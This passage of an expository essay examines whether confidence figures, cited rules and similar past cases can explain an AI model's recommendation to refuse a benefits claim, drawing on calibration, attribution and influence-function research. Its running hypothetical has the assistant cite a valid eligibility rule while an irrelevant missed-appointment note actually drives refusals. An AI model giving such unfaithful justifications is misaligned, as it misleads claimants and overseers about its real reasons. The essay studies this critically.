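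They also found that models give higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own. They placed each possible answer in either the model's or the user's part of the conversation, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence in the model's "own" answers was higher by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked. The experimenters had supplied all the answers, including the wrong ones, so the higher confidence can't have come from the model's reasons for choosing them. An office could apply this finding by showing the assistant's recommendation to the model as if a caseworker had written it, then asking for a confidence figure.

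One likely reason for the damage is that people prefer confident answers, so training on their preferences rewards confidence. Another is that developers measure progress with benchmarks that reward guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right is always worth making. But post-training doesn't have to harm calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's token-level confidence as a reward and reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

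### Whether stated confidence matches the model's own uncertainty

A confidence figure can be faithful or unfaithful, like any other statement a model makes about itself. Suppose the assistant recommends refusal in all 20 runs and says it is certain. That statement is faithful in the sense that it matches the assistant's behaviour, even if refusal is wrong half the time. If an office then uses its records to correct the figure to 50%, the figure becomes calibrated but is no longer a report of anything inside the model.

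*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares how decisively a model words its claims with how often it contradicts them when sampled again. A score of 1 means that wording and consistency match perfectly, and 0.5 means that they are unrelated. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

The mismatch could arise because the model has no useful information about its own reliability, or because that information doesn't affect the confidence it states. Evidence from small models favours the second explanation. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Probes on the same models' activations separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

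Miao and Ungar reach a similar conclusion with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence, and found that the two probes read almost perpendicular directions in the activations. They infer that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but fails to say so. The geometry alone doesn't prove this. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, the covariance between the two readings is

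$$w_1^\top \Sigma \, w_2$$

which can be large even when $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular. Their practical result is more persuasive. When they read the first probe's estimate and pushed the model's activations so that its stated figure would match, calibration error fell by a factor of four to seven. The information was there to use.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account, based mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They asked whether the model computes its confidence when asked for it or while answering. They took activations from the line break just after an answer the model was confident about and inserted them at the same position after an answer it was unsure of. The model's stated confidence in the second answer rose, although the question and answer were unchanged. Blocking attention to different parts of the text produced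 results suggesting that the model gathers information about the answer at that line break and retrieves it later. The stored information also explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

The two findings are compatible because a model may store an assessment of its answer and report it accurately even when that assessment is only loosely related to whether the answer is right. The larger model's assessment was informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. But even a faithful report of 90% confidence would give the claimant no information about the missed appointment.

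### How readers respond

Most users never see a confidence figure and have to judge from the wording. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | AUROC of the model's own confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
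|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. This may be partly because the experimenters deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. As a result, the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and readers had no way of knowing that the questions were unusually hard.

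Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A caseworker may therefore trust a refusal more, without good reason, when it comes with three paragraphs of support instead of one sentence. Wording about uncertainty also had a strong effect, with people less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". This effect was more useful, because when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' judgments became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They simulated this by selecting from responses they already had, so nobody used a system that worked this way.

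In the multiple-choice experiments, matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's judgments about the model, but not the accuracy of the answers they gave after seeing the model's. When people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so they could learn that an answer was doubtful without knowing what to replace it with. A caseworker who knows the regulations is better placed to correct a doubtful answer, if she has time to reread the file when the figure is low.

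## What comparable cases establish

A caseworker who doubts the recommendation can look at the 20 similar claims beside it, 17 of which the office refused. But a screen can present very different material as "similar cases", and each kind is evidence of something else:

| What the screen shows | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers' past decisions | What the office usually did with such claims |
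| The assistant's own outputs on similar files | How the assistant behaves on such files |
| Training examples with a high estimated influence | What the model may have learned the output from |
| Training text that matches the output | Where the same words occur in the training data |

Caseworkers decided the claims in the example. If the 17 refusals were instead the assistant's earlier recommendations, they would show only that the assistant is fairly consistent. A caseworker who mistook them for her colleagues' decisions would be treating the assistant's earlier recommendations as independent support for its current one.

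### How software measures similarity

Software has to turn each claim into numbers before it can compare them. It can use features that someone has chosen, such as income, and calculate a distance:

$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j (x_j - x'_j)^2}$$

where $x_j$ and $x'_j$ are the values of feature $j$ in the two claims and $w_j$ is the weight of that feature. Or it can run both files through a language model and compare the activations $h$ and $h'$, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

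$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert h' \rVert}$$

Suppose the claimant's income is £40 over the limit, she missed one appointment, and she has a medical condition. The office has three past claims to compare with hers. Both distances below treat £100 of income as equal to one missed appointment or to a difference in medical condition. The cosines are invented.

| Past claim | Income over limit | Missed appointments | Medical condition | Decision | Distance by income and appointments | Distance by income and medical condition | Cosine of activations |
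|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £50 | 1 | No | Refused | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| B | £90 | 1 | Yes | Refused | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| C | £40 | 0 | Yes | Approved | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 |

The most similar claim is different under each measure. Claim C, the only approval, matches perfectly if the software compares income and medical condition, but ranks last if it compares income and appointments. If the rules exempt some people with a medical condition and don't depend on attendance, C is the best comparison. Choosing which features to compare is therefore partly a legal judgment, even if a programmer makes it.

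Measuring the distance between activations avoids having to choose features, but it is hard to know what that distance reflects. Two files might be close because the same caseworker wrote both. The distance does at least reflect how the model represents the files, though the output may depend on a small part of the activations in which they differ.

### What 17 refusals in 20 cases show

The refusal rate among the 20 claims is 85%. With so few claims, the rate among all comparable claims could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

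$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.85$ and $n = 20$, the 95% confidence interval ($z = 1.96$) runs from about 64% to 95%. The office may have approved as many as a third of such claims.

The interval assumes that the 20 claims are a random sample of comparable claims, which they probably aren't. Suppose the office has 600 comparable claims on record and refused 330 of them, or 55%. The software searches them after the assistant has answered and includes the word "refuse" in its search, so it favours files that contain refusal letters. If a refused claim is $s$ times as likely to appear on the screen as an approved one, then approximately

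$$\frac{q}{1-q} = s \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the refusal rate among the comparable claims and $q$ is the expected rate on the screen. With $p = 0.55$, a value of $s = 2$ gives 71%, and $s = 4.6$ gives 85%. The true rate of 55% then lies outside the Wilson interval, which allows for chance but not for biased selection.

Someone who tries several similarity measures and keeps the one with the most convincing results will introduce the same bias, perhaps unintentionally. Comparing claims by the model's activations can also introduce it. The activations just before the answer already contain the information that leads the model to write "refuse", so the nearest claims will tend to be ones the model would also refuse. The office can avoid most of this bias by fixing the measure and the number of cases in advance, and by searching only on the facts of the claim.

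Even an unbiased sample can be a poor guide to what the office should do. Suppose caseworkers used to refuse people for missing appointments, with no legal basis, and five of the 17 refusals were for that reason. Correct decisions would have produced 12 refusals, or 60%. If the office trains the assistant on these claims or includes them in its input, the assistant may repeat the practice. Caseworkers who see 17 refusals in 20 may then confirm the next one. That refusal would make the records more consistent but no more correct, and would appear among the similar cases for a later claimant.

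### Whether similar cases help people catch mistakes

Experiments on this have produced conflicting results. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared example-based explanations with ones that highlight features, on two prediction tasks where the model was right 62.5% of the time. People given examples did better than both the model alone and people without the model. When the model was wrong, people's accuracy fell with highlighted features but not with examples.

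*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found nearly the opposite, that good examples can make people overconfident in wrong suggestions. It cites two studies with similar results. In Wang and Yin's study, highlighted features helped people accept correct predictions and reject incorrect ones, but examples did not. In Morrison and colleagues' study, domain experts were more easily misled when a wrong recommendation came with a correct example. Sun cites fact-checking research in which examples did little to help people judge claims, and explanations could lead people to rely on advice that was demonstrably wrong.

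The findings may differ because examples help when people can see that they don't fit, but mislead when they fit well and the output is still wrong. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference. The caseworker is at greater risk of being misled if the 20 files really resemble the claimant's, and her expertise may not protect her.

Examples can also help people predict what a model will do. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked people to predict whether an image classifier would label a picture correctly. People predicted better when they also saw the picture's nearest neighbours according to the classifier's internal features. But the neighbours also seemed to change how people themselves classified the picture. A caseworker who sees 17 refusals may likewise start to read the file as a refusal, which is a problem if her job is to check the assistant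 independently.

### Prototypes and surrogate models

Some classifiers compare each input with a few typical examples, called prototypes, and calculate the output from the similarities. In such a classifier the prototypes really are part of the cause. Large language models don't work this way, so Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, train a simpler model, a surrogate, to imitate the language model's classifications. Their method, ProtoSurE, works as follows:

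1. It splits the text into sentences and turns each one into a vector, using a text encoder of its own.
2. It measures the cosine similarity between each sentence and a set of prototype vectors, which start as the centres of clusters of training sentences.
3. It multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds up the results for each category.
4. It labels each prototype with the nearest sentence in the training data, so that people can read it.

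In one example, a hotel review has three sentences, which match prototypes about cleanliness, service and breakfast. The first sentence has a similarity of 0.92 to its prototype and a weight of 0.95, so it contributes 0.87 to the positive category. The other two contribute 0.70 and 0.45. The positive category's total is 2.02, compared with 0.45 for the negative category.

This is a completely faithful explanation of the surrogate, because anyone can check the sum, but it may not be faithful to the language model. Across four open models and four datasets, the surrogate chose the same category as the language model 89.6% of the time on average, but only 70.2% for one small model on encyclopedia texts. Where the two disagree, the surrogate can't explain the language model's output.

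A surrogate and a language model may agree for different reasons. If two models each classify 95% of reviews correctly as positive or negative, they must agree on at least 90% of them, however differently they work. Wei and colleagues tried to increase agreement by giving the surrogate scores for how much each word mattered to the language model. Agreement rose by only 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, so the surrogate can imitate the outputs almost as well without information about what the language model relied on.

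Deletion tests are more relevant, and ProtoSurE generally did better on them than SHAP, Integrated Gradients and two other methods. But on GPT-4o-mini, its comprehensiveness was only 0.005, the highest of the methods tested, so removing the sentences it rated most important hardly changed the probability of the answer.

In the benefits example, a surrogate might learn to predict refusals from sentences about income and agree with the assistant on nine claims out of ten. It would then show the claimant a typical sentence about high income even if the appointment note had changed the assistant's recommendation. That sentence would come from the surrogate's training data and might not be in the assistant's. The office could test the surrogate by changing the note and running both models again. If the assistant's output changes and the surrogate's does not, the surrogate is missing the influence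 the claimant is asking about.

### Estimating the influence of training examples

Unlike a surrogate's prototypes, training examples helped shape the model. To find out how much one example mattered, a developer could remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for every example would take far too much computation. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

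Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss, which measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts a text $z$. If $\theta^*$ stands for the weights after training, the influence of training example $z$ on an output $z'$ is

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z', \theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

The gradients, written $\nabla L$, describe how the loss on each text would change if the weights changed slightly. The Hessian, $H$, describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on $z'$ would rise if the developer removed $z$ from the training data.

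Suppose a model has a single weight and 1,000 training examples. If the gradients are 0.6 for the output and 0.5 for one training example, and the curvature is 2, the influence is $0.6 \times 0.5 / 2 = 0.15$. Removing that example would raise the loss on the output by about $0.15 / 1{,}000 = 0.00015$.

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, where the curvature is positive in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate this assumption, partly because developers rarely train them to convergence.

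The Hessian is also too large to compute. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three ways round this:

- GradSim ignores curvature and simply measures how similar the two gradients are.
- TrackStar estimates curvature from compressed gradients.
- K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two much smaller matrices.

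Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, use the approximation

$$H \approx G^\top G + \lambda I$$

where each row of $G$ is the compressed gradient of one training example and $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the matrix invertible. They save more memory by keeping only the directions in which the gradients vary most.

In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. LoRIF has since scaled to 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. That might cover a benefits office's own training data, but not the trillions of tokens used to pretrain the underlying model.

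### Whether removing influential examples changes the output

Li and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining a small GPT-2 model. They removed 50 of its 1,024 training texts one at a time and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.40, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method. The estimates are much better than chance but often rank texts in the wrong order.

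The effect of a single example may not last until the end of training. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) inserted a 194-token passage once, early in the training of a small model, and compared the result with runs that were otherwise nearly identical. Fifty steps later, the passage was roughly 4% more probable per token. At the end of training, more than 9,000 steps later, they could not detect a difference. But for one of the two passages tested this way, the final comparison could have missed an effect as large as the original.

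More exact calculations of influence do not remove the problem. *MAGIC* (2025) calculates influence by working back through the actual training steps and reports near-exact predictions. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on small models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Within stretches of 100 training steps, its predictions had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the results of retraining. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps, the calculation overflowed, and a corrected version reached only 0.17 to 0.22, which could be chance. Rankings of individual blocks of text also failed to carry over to runs with a different random seed, where the correlation was at most 0.09. If that holds more widely, a claim that a model learned something from a particular document may be true only of a single training run.

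The effects of whole groups of examples are easier to find. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked arithmetic examples from a later part of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems. It solved 148 when they instead removed the same amount of text at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have failed partly because it hadn't learned the format. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. Retraining without the ten examples estimated to be most influential for each fact made the false answers less frequent.

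Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, had less success with a general habit, declining to answer unanswerable questions. In each of four models, they selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest estimated influence on this habit. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their responses changed the habit much more than rewriting those of random examples did. The method had evidently found examples that matter in some way, but rewriting an example gives the model something new to learn, so the effect does not show that the original example caused the habit.

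Removing one training example can also have little effect because the model can learn the same thing from others. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) used invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it. It found that redundant and distracting documents made attribution estimates worse.

### Relevant examples and influential ones

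In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, then tried to identify which training examples led to the model's harmful answers. Influence methods pointed to a harmful example at most 7.3% of the time, while a simple comparison of activations did so 97.7% of the time.

This test assumes that the harmful examples were the influential ones. That is reasonable there but not always, because an example can look relevant to a reader and have little effect on the model. The LoRIF experiments measured relevance and effect separately on a model with 7 billion parameters. Another language model rated the relevance of the top example from 1 to 5, and effect was how far one extra training step on the selected examples raised the probability of the answer. Selecting examples by comparing activations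 scored 2.83 for relevance and 0.144 for effect. LoGRA, an earlier influence method, scored 2.49 and 0.546, and LoRIF scored 3.04 and 0.986.

Sindlinger and colleagues also studied facts that their models learned only when the training data contained the relevant sentences. At most 35% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both entities in the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland for the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, though one would expect such sentences to rank highest. Many of the others mentioned only one of the two, which may well help a model learn the fact, but some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

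An influence list for the refused claim could therefore contain old decisions that look irrelevant but mattered, and others listed by mistake. A claimant cannot tell them apart by reading them.

### Searching the training data for the same words

Text matching takes much less computation because it does not involve the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the 4.6 trillion training tokens of OLMo, a family of open models. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps those that are long or contain rare words, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

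If a person typed the same answer, the tool would find the same matches. Liu and colleagues therefore warn users not to interpret the matching documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. The documents can still be useful, for example to show that a seemingly original phrase appeared earlier.

Exact matching can miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace, which uses exact matching, often failed to rank the source first for longer pieces of code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace can also overstate a match. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that the tool merges overlapping stretches of text, so the highlighted passage may never occur as a whole in the training data.

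Matching outputs to training text is especially uninformative about decisions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgments and found 86% of the copied tokens in the reasoning, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision. This may be largely because decisions are short, but the benefits assistant's decisions are short too. The word "refuse" occurs in many documents, and finding them would not explain why the assistant wrote it about this claimant.

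### Rerunning the model on matched pairs

The assistant's outputs on similar files are much more informative if someone writes the files for comparison. A matched pair is a claim and a second version of it in which only the appointment note has changed. The two versions of the claimant's own file are one such pair. The assistant refused the claim in 82 of 100 runs when the note recorded a missed appointment, and in 47 of 100 when it recorded a kept one. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 23 to 47.

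To find out whether the assistant does this generally, the office could make pairs from 200 past claims and run each version once:

| | Refuse if appointment kept | Approve if appointment kept |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if appointment missed | 90 | 44 |
| Approve if appointment missed | 6 | 60 |

The recommendation changed in 50 pairs: 44 changes went against the person who missed the appointment and 6 went the other way. If the note had no effect, random variation between runs would produce changes in both directions about equally often. The missed appointment raised the refusal rate by $(44 - 6)/200$, or 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 25.

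Changing one fact in a claim and keeping the rest comes closer to showing a cause than any other evidence from comparable cases. Because only one fact differs, the two claims are clearly comparable and the office doesn't need a similarity measure. It also tests the assistant itself, not a surrogate or an estimate of what retraining would do, and it doesn't need access to the model's weights.

The result still only relates inputs to outputs. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of information at a time, samples several new answers, and describes this as measuring dependence, not internal reliance. A pair can also fail to show the note's influence if her income would have led to refusal anyway.

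If the software selects the 20 past claims by their similarity to the file and gives them to the assistant, changing the note may also change which claims it selects. The office can measure the effect of the note by itself by keeping the 20 claims fixed. Letting the software search again also includes any effect through the selected claims, which the claimant has just as much reason to care about. The office can also test the effect of the past claims by leaving her file unchanged and changing some of the 17 refusals to approvals.

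A pair also can't show whether the assistant penalises people for missing an appointment or favours people for keeping one. Either could produce the 35-point gap. A third version of the file, with no appointment on record, would help to separate the two. If the assistant refuses that version about 47% of the time, the missed appointment counts against her. If it refuses it about 82% of the time, she is being treated like someone who never had an appointment, and people who kept theirs are getting an advantage that the rules may not allow.

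## Whether such evidence can stand in for an explanation

A benefits office could run matched pairs whenever someone contests a refusal, but a caseworker with a full day's files will usually have only the cited rule, the 90% figure and the 20 past claims. Whether these are enough depends on why she or the claimant wants an explanation.

### Trusting a system that nobody understands

Doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use this example to argue that trust does not require understanding. Drawing on the ethicist Alex John London, they say people trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argued in 2021 that evidence of reliability can justify a doctor in believing an opaque medical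 AI system's output, but does not by itself justify acting on it.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for the refused claim. In a clinical trial, researchers see which patients recover, but a benefits office knows the right answer for few of its claims. A patient whose pain continues can also go back to the doctor, while a wrongly refused claimant may not know the decision was wrong. The argument would be much stronger if independent reviewers reassessed a random sample of claims without seeing the assistant's recommendations.

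In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) defends the use of opaque AI in science but rejects the view, attributed to him by his critic Inkeri Koskinen, that reliability is enough. He wants the models to be accurate, validated by experts, designed together with scientists and continuously monitored. He also wants their after-the-fact explanations to be understandable, plausible, consistent and "sufficiently faithful", where how faithful they must be depends on what is at stake. The benefits assistant's explanation would probably not be faithful enough if it cited the rule and left out the note that tipped the recommendation, however accurate the assistant was.

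Babic and colleagues add the condition that the decision must be justifiable. There must be good moral reasons for how the system distributes benefits and harms, for the process it follows, or both. The refusal seems to meet this condition if the eligibility rule is fair and covers the claim.

One of Babic and colleagues' own examples suggests that this could miss a bias. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They argue that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust in it, since people who learned about the car would trust the system less. But those people would be right to trust it less, and they could find out about the car only by learning how the system works. A patient low in the queue might have a perfectly good justification for his place, and the system's accuracy might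 hardly suffer. The missed appointment could affect the benefits assistant in the same way. Babic and colleagues could reply that the bias would appear in the pattern of outcomes, which they also want people to examine, but it would appear there only if someone had recorded which car each patient drove.

### A valid reason that made no difference

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that people mostly want justifications. In her example, a bank that refuses a loan may give any legitimate reason that fits the data, such as a low credit score, even if it doesn't know what led its algorithm to refuse.

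In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) answer with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences out of racism but always cites their lack of remorse. They suppose that lack of remorse is a legitimate ground for a harsher sentence. Each judgment then looks sound by itself, but the judge never applies the same ground to white defendants.

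The assistant could apply a valid rule just as selectively. Suppose two claimants are each £40 over the income limit, so the rule bars both, but only one missed an appointment. If the earlier rates hold, the assistant recommends refusing the one who missed it 82% of the time and the other 47% of the time. Every refusal cites the rule correctly, so a caseworker who checks them one by one will find nothing wrong, even though the office is enforcing the rule much more strictly against people who miss appointments.

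Babic and Cohen mainly criticise methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain a complex model through a simpler approximation. They compare these methods to a court clerk who tells a defendant that he was denied parole because he lacked a high school equivalency diploma. The clerk doesn't know the judge's reasons, but has noticed that everyone who got parole that morning had the diploma. If they had all worn blue T-shirts, the clerk would know not to offer that as the reason, but an algorithm that only optimises for a good approximation can't distinguish the two patterns.

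They argue that such explanations do not give the actual reasons for a decision, support blame or guide what people do next. In their hypothetical example, a neural network decides whom a law school admits. A straight-line approximation suggests that an applicant with a test score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires about 3.4. If she relies on the approximation, she may be rejected again.

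The claimant could similarly work fewer hours to bring her income under the limit, apply again, and find that the note still counts against her. But she would still have learned from the citation that she was not entitled to the benefit at her old income.

Their article with Savulescu comes closer to Hadfield's position. It argues that the actual reasons behind large models' outputs are inaccessible, so people should offer justifications and present them only as justifications. That is more honest than the clerk's answer, but it still would not help the claimant discover that the assistant enforced the rule selectively.

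### Models that are interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, where the stakes are high, developers should avoid the problem by using interpretable models. An interpretable model, such as a points system or a short list of rules, is simple enough for a person to follow how each input contributes to the result, so it serves as its own explanation. Babic and Cohen cite a three-rule model that was as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, on data from one Florida county. Rudin also argued that if many different models do about equally well on a task, at least one of them is probably interpretable.

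One objection is mathematical. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models a developer could use, $\mathcal{I}$ the interpretable ones among them, and $L(f)$ the expected error of model $f$. Then

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{I}} L(f) \ge \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f)$$

The best interpretable model can't beat the best model overall, but the two can be equal under the formula. Rudin claims there is often little difference between them when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and previous convictions. In the law school example, a straight line makes 9 mistakes on 150 applicants and the neural network makes 6.

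Text and images are a more serious problem for her position, because a single word or pixel means little without the others. Nobody has a short list of rules for understanding a doctor's letter, for example. Babic and colleagues still favour interpretable models where they are feasible, but doubt that these can always replace a large model on such data.

A benefits office could, however, separate reading the file from deciding the claim. The language model would extract the claimant's income and medical condition and show the passages they came from. A caseworker would check these facts, and published rules would then determine the result. The missed appointment could not affect that last step because the rules would not use it.

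This works only where the law depends on facts that someone can look up. If an exemption covers people whose condition "substantially" limits their work, someone has to judge how severe the condition is. A model that has read about the missed appointment might judge the condition less severe, so the office should remove the note before asking the model.

Babic and Cohen propose a presumption in favour of interpretable models rather than a universal requirement, partly because a ban on complex models could hold back innovation. They would accept some loss of accuracy in criminal justice and organ allocation, where people may want to appeal and public trust matters. Benefit decisions seem similar enough for the same presumption to apply.

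### What reasons are for

The argument from reliability treats an explanation as a way to decide whether to trust an output. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, identify other purposes that reasons serve in law. Having to write reasons makes officials more careful, and sometimes they discover that they can't defend the decision they first favoured. Giving reasons also helps people contest decisions and shows respect for their ability to consider the reasons and disagree. It strengthens an institution's authority by making it more accountable, making its decisions easier to accept and guiding future conduct.

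Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that automated explanations are poorly suited to most of these purposes but very good at strengthening authority. They consider this dangerous because an explanation can persuade people to trust a system without making the system more trustworthy.

The three kinds of evidence in the benefits example serve these purposes to different degrees:

| Purpose | Cited rule | Confidence figure | Past claims |
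|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting the refusal | The claimant can argue that the rule doesn't cover her | A low figure supports a request for review | She can point to similar people whom the office approved |
| Correcting the assistant | Developers can find rules it misreads | With recorded outcomes, they can find where it is overconfident | They can find bad decisions it may have learned from |
| Respecting the claimant | She gets a reason she can assess | She learns only how the office rates the recommendation | She learns how the office treated others |
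| Holding someone responsible | A caseworker can adopt the reason and defend it | It can show that the office knew of a risk | They can show that the office treated people inconsistently |

Together they give the claimant a good deal to use in her argument. But if nothing on the screen suggests that the note had an influence, she can't contest that influence and the developers can't correct it.

Babic and colleagues suggest that giving someone a justification can affirm her dignity even if it changes nothing else. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues question whether text from a machine can do this. The first claim seems more plausible when a caseworker has read the file and stands behind the reason.

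The caseworker can also make the cited rule a real reason for the decision. Suppose she checks that the rule applies, refuses the claim because it does, and would otherwise have approved it. Then "We refused your claim because of the eligibility rule" is a faithful explanation of her decision, whatever led the assistant to its recommendation. This seems to be the best case for letting a citation stand in for an explanation of the model's output, but it depends on her checking, which Ding and colleagues found people rarely do.

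Responsibility is a harder case because, as Babic and Cohen point out, blame depends on why someone acted. A doctor who orders unnecessary tests to make money deserves blame even if one of them happens to reveal a tumour. Babic and Cohen also accept the view that people can appropriately resent an algorithm. The claimant doesn't need that view to blame the people who introduced the assistant without testing whether irrelevant facts affected it. But she does need to know what they tested, which the three items on the screen don't show.

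### When three items agree

A caseworker may find a suitable rule, a high confidence figure and 17 refusals more convincing together than separately. How much more convincing they should be depends on whether they are independent. Let $R$ mean that refusal is right, $\bar{R}$ that it is wrong, and $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ the three items. By Bayes' rule, the odds that refusal is right are

$$\frac{P(R)}{P(\bar{R})} \times \frac{P(e_1 \mid R)}{P(e_1 \mid \bar{R})} \times \frac{P(e_2 \mid R, e_1)}{P(e_2 \mid \bar{R}, e_1)} \times \frac{P(e_3 \mid R, e_1, e_2)}{P(e_3 \mid \bar{R}, e_1, e_2)}$$

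Suppose that refusal is right for half of the claims, and that each of three items is three times as likely to appear when refusal is right as when it is wrong. If the items are independent in both situations and all three appear, the odds that refusal is right are $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ to 1, a probability of 96%. If the second and third items always accompany the first, the last two factors equal 1, and the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%.

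The benefits example is probably closer to 75%. The assistant recommends refusal, adds a rule that fits, and then states its confidence, which models tend to overstate. If the software includes the word "refuse" in its search for similar claims, the past claims it finds also depend on the recommendation. The rule, the stated confidence and the past claims might look much the same if the refusal were a mistake.

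Separating the steps would still leave some connections between them. If the office trained the assistant on its old decisions, the recommendation and the past claims can contain the same mistakes. An incorrect income figure in the file could affect all three items, and the claimant may be the only person who can spot it.

Similar doubts apply to agreement between explanation methods. Peters suggests that developers can be more confident in a feature if LIME, SHAP and other methods all highlight it. That is reasonable if the methods fail in different ways, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients, for example, are subject to the same impossibility theorem. He also recommends masking or changing the highlighted features, which adds more than another highlighting method would because it tests the model directly.

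The office can make the evidence more independent. The caseworker could look for the relevant rule before she sees the recommendation, and separate software could select past claims using only the facts. The office could also measure how often refusals with all three items are right. If reviewers examined 60 such refusals and found that 45 were right, the estimate would be about 75%, whatever figure the multiplication gave.

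### The charge of a double standard

People also misreport their reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would.

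Institutions accept explanations from people anyway. Babic and colleagues note that an American appeal judge typically reviews the reasons a trial judge gave, without trying to discover what really motivated the decision. Peters describes a neuroradiologist who supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by citing plaques on a scan, her training and her record of accurate diagnoses. Her evidence is similar to a citation and a confidence figure, and colleagues would accept it although nobody can inspect her reasoning. Peters argues that if opacity made trust impossible, nobody could trust any scientist.

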